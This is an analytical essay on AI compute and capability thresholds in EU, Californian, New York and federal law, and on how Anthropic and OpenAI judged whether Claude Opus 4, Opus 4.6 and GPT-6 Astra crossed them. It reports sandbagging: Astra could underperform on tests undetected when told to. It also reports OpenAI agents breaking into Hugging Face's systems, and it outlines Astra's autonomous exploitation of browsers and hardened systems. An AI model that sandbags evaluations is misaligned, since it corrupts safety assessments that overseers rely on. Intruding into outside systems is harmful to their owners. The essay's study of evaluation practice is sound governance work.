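Lawmakers have written training compute into statute, while perplexity is so far only a proposed measure. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York attach duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶. None of these governments published a derivation of its figure, so it matters a good deal who can change it.

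### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns, on every token of text. For such a model, a good estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in training. Each token costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on its way through the model, and about four more when the training algorithm works backwards to find out how each parameter should change. Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and for those *N* counts only the active parameters.

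Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That agrees with the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models. The total is nearly four times the European threshold but 38 per cent of the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ with a model of this size.

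Anyone who knows the hardware can instead estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full capacity for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 53,000 chip-weeks, and more in practice because chips seldom run at full capacity.

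The formula does not specify which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. They wrote that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and that measuring every new version would be a nuisance. European lawmakers chose a broader count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The broader counts are the better choice because recent models depend so heavily on reinforcement learning.

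### Where the two figures came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American policy in October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions under which companies must report on their models. The threshold applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

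The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10²⁶ threshold, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The interim threshold had been in place for less than fifteen months. Epoch AI estimates that the first general-purpose model to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released to the public in February 2025.

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023, and the AI Act became law in August 2024. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler explain the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds by which models each would cover. No known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time, so the American rule covered only future systems with abilities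 that nobody had yet seen. The European threshold also covered the best models already in use, such as GPT-4, which might have shown early signs of dangerous capabilities. The Act refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that its drafters meant the threshold to move as those models improved.

These reasons are sensible, but two scholars supplied them after the figures were chosen. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification in any policy using either figure for choosing it over a larger or smaller one. Both figures are also exact powers of ten, and it is very unlikely that evidence about danger pointed to such round numbers in both the US and the EU.

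American lawmakers then reused the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 1047 of 2024 combined it with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) recounts that the Biden administration used the figure to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. The Trump administration dropped that framework in May 2025. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

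Reusing a figure lets a company do one calculation for several laws, but a figure that suits one purpose may be badly wrong for another. The laws do different jobs, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* observes of the executive order and the AI Act. The order used 10²⁶ to set when a company had to inform the government. The Diffusion Framework used it to help decide which models came under trade controls, where a false alarm burdens a company far more than a report does. California and New York both took 10²⁶ from the same place, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

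### Who may change them

| Law | Figure | Who may change it | On what evidence | How fast | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting four other officials | Left to the Secretary | "As needed on a regular basis" | Rule proposed but never finished; order revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission, subject to a veto | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or hardware | Three to six months after the Commission acts | No change as of April 2026 |
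| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | California's legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Recent evidence, and thresholds in other laws and standards | Yearly advice, then an ordinary bill | Yearly advice starts in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | New York's legislature | Left to legislators | An ordinary bill | Act takes effect in January 2027 |

The Commission has the strongest of the surviving powers. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that avoids reopening the whole statute. It must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can then block the change within three months, or six if either asks for longer. This is quick for legislation but less so compared with the pace of AI development, since the compute used in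 leading training runs was doubling about every six months when Heim and Koessler wrote.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms get more capability from each operation, which is a reason to lower it. But they also bring powerful models within reach of start-ups and universities, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator does not want to supervise all of these developers. If tests show that models just above the threshold are harmless, that is another reason to raise it.

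Heim and Koessler suspect that the Act's reference to hardware efficiency is a mistake. Cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold, but they don't make an operation more dangerous. On their rather optimistic figures for 2024, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million and 10²⁵ about $7 million. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as they report for machine-learning chips, the larger run will cost $7 million after about seven years. They also note that the Act's list omits better knowledge of which models are dangerous, which they consider the most important reason for changing a threshold.

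Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. (Epoch AI puts the French model Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.) Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of AI's dangers, also supported a revision. Nine months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Hesitation has some merit, because a company planning a long training run wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. But the Commission's duty to keep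 the threshold up to date means little if it can postpone the decision indefinitely.

#### Exceptions and guidelines

The Commission can also make exceptions to the threshold for individual models, so 10²⁵ in effect determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With that notice, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of its users.

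This is a good design for a crude threshold because it allows for mistakes in both directions, though it probably works better for models wrongly included than for those wrongly left out. A company knows when its model is above the line and has an incentive to argue for an exception, whereas a dangerous model below the line stays outside the rules until somebody notices it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August. A year earlier, Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above 10²⁵ worldwide, so even the models covered automatically would keep the unit busy.

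In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on these duties, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. The guidelines kept the 10²⁵ threshold and explained how to count compute towards it. Providers may use either the parameter formula or the chip count. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Such counting rules can affect which companies are covered, much as a new threshold would, and the Commission can rewrite them without giving Parliament or the Council a veto.

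#### California's yearly review

When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, the factors it must consider include the views of academics and industry, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. The department must also look for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can check. These last two requirements favour training compute almost regardless of how well it tracks danger. The instruction to consider other laws is reasonable, but it makes copying their thresholds part of the procedure.

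### Is compute a good proxy?

Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Because each of these relationships is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it for practical reasons. A company can estimate it cheaply before training starts and cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. A cloud provider can check it without seeing inside the model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

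For these reasons they want compute used only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer attention, and test results would then determine the safeguards. Similarly, American environmental regulators start a full risk assessment only after a contaminant passes a set concentration. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were divided about the role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that nobody should use one alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

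*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) strengthens this case by distinguishing rules about process, such as a duty to register a model, from rules that forbid a company to deploy it. If a registration rule catches a harmless model, the only harm is some unnecessary paperwork. *F* in the previous section's formula is then tiny, so acting on weak evidence is rational. The formula provides much less support for banning models based on their training compute.

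Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too unstable for any fixed number. Researchers have predicted poorly which abilities will appear at which scale, and some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold. Companies can also game loosely defined rules for counting operations. She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, and that uses an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

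Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, at roughly fivefold. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers trained their model on about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above they used about 7.2 × 10²³ and 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations respectively. Still, the two models came out only seven months apart, and a saving of that size in that time weakens the case for a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of compute thresholds.

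#### How many models are over the line

When Heim and Koessler wrote, only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and none was known to have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI later listed 33 models above 10²⁵ up to the middle of 2025 and could not rule out another 22. The list puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, which is 46 times the European threshold. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

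Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶, with 90 per cent intervals of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148. These totals include models that companies may never offer in Europe or America and leave out modified versions that might bring new companies under the rules, so they are not counts of regulated models. Even so, a threshold that marked the frontier in 2023 now covers many models well behind the frontier.

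Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could just about supervise. That supports Hooker's preference for a threshold that adjusts automatically. But a moving threshold can rise past models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can help somebody build a weapon, it will still be able to do so after a competitor trains one twenty times larger, but the threshold will no longer cover it.

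The list also shows that outsiders often cannot check compute precisely. Epoch AI rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average for models of known size. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is under the European threshold, but the benchmark method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over it. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI's range runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, almost the whole distance between the two legal thresholds. Heim and Koessler are right that a cloud provider could verify the true figure, but a regulator without the provider's records has to rely on what the developer reports.

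#### Reasoning time and distillation

Training compute also doesn't count the computation a model does after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems if it is allowed more of them. A model below the legal threshold might therefore perform like one above it, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats as a threat to the whole approach. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that improvements made after pretraining were already worth between 5 and 20 times as much training compute, but were unlikely to let a model skip generations. The second judgment now looks too confident, given the gap in capability between GPT-4o and o1 at nearly the same loss. However, a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of its reasoning time if it were given 100,000 times the usual amount.

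Adding inference compute to the legal total would not work well. Llama 3.1-405B needs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token. If its users generated a trillion tokens a day, they would use another 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days, and the total would reflect the model's popularity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10²⁶ for pretraining and adding a second, smaller threshold. That seems more workable, although both thresholds would need to be justified.

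Distillation is a more direct way to stay below a threshold. A developer trains a large teacher model, then trains a smaller student on its output. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. But the European count also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a teacher the size of Llama 3.1-405B generated all 15 trillion tokens, that alone would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put the student over the threshold. If it generated only one trillion, the total would be about 7.1 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

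*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the Commission could still catch such a distilled model through its benchmark results. New York's legislators addressed the problem in the bill they passed in June 2025, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. This is better than lowering the general threshold, which would bring in many companies that had never used a powerful teacher model.

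Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, that compute is still a fair way to decide which developers a regulator should question, holds up. Hooker is more persuasive about the figures, and a law that let regulators do more than ask questions would need a better basis than a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills before Congress, none enacted by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the 10²⁶ thresholds in California and New York would remain in force if one passed.

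The bills set the decisive threshold at different points. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would require models to meet government safety standards and would put government evaluators inside the companies. Under both, evaluation results would matter more than the size of the training run, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, varied its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*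 (2026).

The SAFE AI Act also contains a new kind of threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could require companies to "specify" and "adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing frontier models, most obviously training compute. A compute limit would restrict how much more compute a company could use from one model to the next, and officials could tighten or relax it without a new statute. It would need much better evidence than a reporting rule, since a mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

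Before a regulator can test models, someone has to decide which ones to test. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the definition of a frontier model among the unsettled points in the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for setting its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵. He argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks is an opponent describing a draft, so his account needs some caution, but the forecasts of model numbers support his general worry about 10²⁵.

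The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would be eight times bigger by then, so any compute threshold Congress chose today would need revising before it was first used.

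## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

An official can calculate from a developer's records whether a training run passed 10²⁵ operations, but no similar calculation shows whether a model can replace a scarce expert or break into a well-defended computer system. For a capability threshold, a company has to run tests, debate the results and decide that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or may have. Models near a threshold tend to produce mixed results, so much of the protection a framework gives depends on what it requires when a model may have crossed the threshold.

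### Ruling in and ruling out

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic distinguished tests that could rule a threshold out from tests that could rule it in. A rule-out test checks for an ability that any model over the threshold would need, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is much more demanding, because the model has to succeed consistently at tasks close to the real danger. It usually requires a trial with human volunteers, which makes it harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

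A rule-out test checks for a skill that a model would need to be dangerous but that does not make it dangerous by itself. When a model passes all of its rule-out tests, the developer can no longer use them as evidence that the model is safe, but passing does not prove that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy at the time required stronger safeguards both for a model that reached a threshold and for one the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's written rule is weaker. Its strictest duties apply once a model reaches a threshold, and if a model only "appears likely" to cross one, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards. In practice, OpenAI has also acted when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, most visibly with Astra.

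One reason to act before danger is proven is that missing a danger can be much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, a developer should act at a 1 per cent chance of danger, and waiting for proof would mean acting far too late. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that a model's status takes longer to determine as it approaches a threshold, so the delay could be considerable. Another reason is that if a company had duties only after somebody proved danger, it could avoid them by testing less. Under a rule-out standard, it could not clear a model it had barely examined.

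However, no finite set of tests can rule out a capability with certainty, so someone still has to decide how large a margin below the threshold is enough.

### The parts of a safety margin

Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60 out of 100 on some test. A developer that waits for a measured score of 60 will miss many dangerous models, because a measured score can be lower than the true score for several reasons.

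One source of uncertainty is sampling error, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets around half the questions right, a test needs about 270 questions to bring the standard error down to 3 percentage points. Real tests can be much shorter. One of OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research consisted of 41 bugs from the company's own experiments. Astra scored 78.05 per cent (32 out of 41), with a standard error of about 6.5 points.

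Test teams also differ. Two competent teams may give the same model different tools, prompts and time limits, and grade its answers differently. Let the standard error from this source be 4 points, although in reality only repeated tests by separate teams could show how large it is. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine by squares:

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

If errors follow a bell curve, a measured score falls more than 1.64 standard errors below the true score only 5 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 5 points, that margin is 8.2 points. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a model whose true score is exactly 60, the developer must set the trigger at about 52.

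Incomplete elicitation needs a separate allowance, because it can only make a model look weaker than it is. Testers may not have found the best prompt, or the model may have refused to answer. The developer also needs an allowance for growth before the next test, since training continues and outsiders build better tools. Neither problem averages out, so both allowances come off in full. With 5 points for elicitation and 7 for growth, the trigger is

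60 − 8.2 − 5 − 7 = 39.8,

or about 40. A developer that insisted on proof would instead wait for a measured score of about 68, which is 60 plus the same 8.2 points. The two standards disagree about every model that scores between 40 and 68.

Writing the margin out like this shows where effort would help. Doubling the number of questions would raise the trigger by less than a point, because the differences between teams would remain. Testing twice as often would raise it by 3.5 points if growth is steady. The choice of 95 per cent is a judgement about costs, and someone who wanted to catch 99 per cent of models at the threshold would multiply by 2.33 and act at about 36. (The remaining 5 or 1 per cent is the chance of missing a model that is exactly at 60. It is not the probability that a model with a given score is dangerous, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.)

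A five-point allowance for elicitation may be much too small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 per cent on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the cut-off of 80. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90. The higher score is a deliberate overestimate, but it shows that the treatment of refusals alone can decide whether a model is above or below a cut-off. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. If a model did this unprompted, a low score would be poor evidence that it lacked the capability being tested.

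### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six short of the level at which it would have a dangerous capability. To check this, a tester has to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform, so the margin may be less precise than it sounds when compared with an allowance in points.

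A sixfold buffer in compute is about 2.6 doublings. If a test score rises by 3 points with each doubling, the buffer equals about 8 points, and if it rises by 8 points, the buffer equals about 21. If the ability appears suddenly, no fixed number of points can represent the buffer. To convert the buffer into points, the testers would need a reliable curve relating compute to each dangerous ability, and they did not have one.

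According to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The revised policy dropped the fixed figure.

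Anthropic was right to drop a number it could not measure, but without it outsiders can no longer tell whether the margin has shrunk. The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. That was a reasonable trade-off, but in the example above it would double the allowance for growth from 7 points to 14, while even perfect elicitation would take only 5 points off the margin.

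Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a later version of the rule, which required full retesting of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated elicitation improvements. If Anthropic had kept the sixfold buffer alongside this rule, effective compute could have grown fourfold between tests, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for all other errors.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

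Anthropic had several levels of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, when it released Claude Opus 4. All its earlier models had run under level 2. Level 3 was required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain biological and similar weapons and use them. It added filters that block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

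The clearest numerical evidence came from a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had set two cut-offs based on its threat analysis. Risk would remain acceptable if Claude improved the plans by 2.8 times or less, and an improvement of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

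| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the lower cut-off of 2.8, and all participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors. The model would have been cleared under a literal reading of the cut-off, but Anthropic decided the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

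The statistics support that decision. If the ±13 is the spread among about nine participants, the standard error of each average is a third of that, or 4.3 points, and the standard error of the ratio is about 0.47. Adding 1.64 standard errors to 2.53 gives an upper limit of 3.3, well past the cut-off. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under level 2, although the participants had used an earlier and probably weaker version of it.

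The upper cut-off of 5 times was much less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off of 0.8 in raw terms. Both the upper and lower cut-offs depend on how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker proxies for the real thing, and kept a similar cut-off to be conservative.

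Anthropic treated scores below 50 per cent on two automated tests of long planning tasks as ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold, and scores above 80 per cent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 on one and 72 on the other. Outside experts who questioned the model found it substantially more worrying in some areas but still poor in others. Anthropic applied level 3 protections as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for level 4 protections.

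In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz approved of this reasoning because "what matters is what we can rule out". Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance, which must have made the decision easier. A company might be less cautious if it had to delay a launch to build the stronger safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Nine months later Anthropic faced a similar question about AI research and reached the opposite decision. The threshold, which it has since reworded, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them.

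Elicitation made the result harder to interpret. On a task of speeding up computer code, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary, puts the resulting speedup at 427-fold, above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic pointed out that success at such a task does not show that a model could do a researcher's job for months, but conceded that a model with very good tools might be close to the threshold.

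Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the tools expected soon. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged in its policy log that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

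This is the best case for the objection that a determination is only staff opinion once tests are saturated (so easy for the model that they yield little information). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that the release was correct but that Anthropic's system for deciding had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

The survey was weak even as a measure of opinion. METR, which had access to the questions, reviewed it in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements in tools, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent and one who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. A developer that should act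 on a 1 per cent chance, or even a 10 per cent chance, learns very little from such answers.

Five of the 16 employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though METR learned that one of them never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result in one direction. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company would use it to decide on level 4.

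Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are another reason for caution. They ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, according to lifearchitect's *The Memo* (2026), which quotes the system card. Some of that range may reflect real differences between jobs, but earlier experiments had already led METR to doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it appeared after the release, so it could not have justified the decision in February. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it appeared without redactions.)

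Expert judgement still has value despite this objection, because Anthropic defined the threshold by a job in its own company and the people who do that job are well placed to judge whether a model has crossed it. METR's suggested improvements are easy to make: more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent. It is harder to decide what a developer should conclude when its rule-out tests stop working. Under the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4, the natural conclusion was that the company could no longer rule the threshold out, but it used a survey to avoid that conclusion.

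Anthropic still did most of what crossing the threshold would have required. The policy called for level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report to meet the second requirement because it did not want compliance to depend on a subjective judgement about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

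Anthropic had no similar fallback for its higher threshold on biological and related weapons. The automated tests were largely saturated there too, and Anthropic called its rule-out "less clear" than it would like. It relied on trials with experts, including one in which participants wrote a difficult laboratory protocol. In earlier rounds it had treated an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning, but for Opus 4.6 it lowered that cutoff to 1.8 after consulting experts. The group using the model averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect the result, but it made a warning less likely in later rounds. A company should explain such a change before it sees the scores.

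### Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did have it, and it released the model two days later. Anthropic had not reached such a conclusion about Opus 4 when it released that model.

The evidence in August consisted of a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. OpenAI then had to find tests that were still hard enough for Astra. It had already retired two older hacking tests because they were too easy, and Astra scored 100 per cent on a newer one, in which a model must exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web code. That score was suspect because, on one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from its training instead.

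OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and could intervene only for safety and to check results. After 29 hours, Astra had taken control of a computer through a widely used browser. The experts then realised this copy lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

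Whether this meets either part of the definition of Critical is still a matter of judgement. For example, two demonstrations do not clearly amount to attacks on "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results as a reason to stay at High, but it chose the more cautious reading.

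The confirmation itself changed little. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had already taken the more disruptive steps. It had restricted Astra on 7 August. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had also stopped some training for two weeks, though Astra was not involved in the break-in. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, lists the resulting protections, including automatic monitoring of the model whenever it uses tools. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, Astra would have spent most of August under weaker ones.

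### The objection that precaution empties the threshold

A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached level 3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. If the safeguards are the same, the company never has to say that a model is dangerous, and may never find out whether it is. The threshold could also stop being useful for sorting models if the company treats every new model as having crossed it.

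So far the thresholds have continued to distinguish between models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under weaker safeguards than Opus 4, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI research. For anyone worried about misuse, having the safeguards in place also matters more than whether the company has proved they are necessary.

The objection grows stronger over time. An unresolved determination does not show whether the threshold is in the right place, and it leaves the company free to change its mind about the safeguards. In June 2025 OpenAI described its preparations for models that might reach High in biology. In September 2026 it was still treating Astra as High only "precautionarily". Astra exceeded the cut-offs on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be too easy to be informative and was considering retiring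 them. It said that laboratory studies with human participants "may ultimately change this conclusion". Until somebody completes such studies, the High threshold will keep safeguards in place without providing much evidence about how dangerous these models are.

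## How company frameworks have revised their thresholds

A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can run more tests or change the threshold. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since September 2023, Google DeepMind three times since May 2024, and OpenAI once since December 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first version as "a living document", and Anthropic describes its policy in the same words. Critics and companies disagree about whether the changes reflect new knowledge or the growing difficulty of keeping old promises, though hardly anyone objects to revision itself.

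### The record

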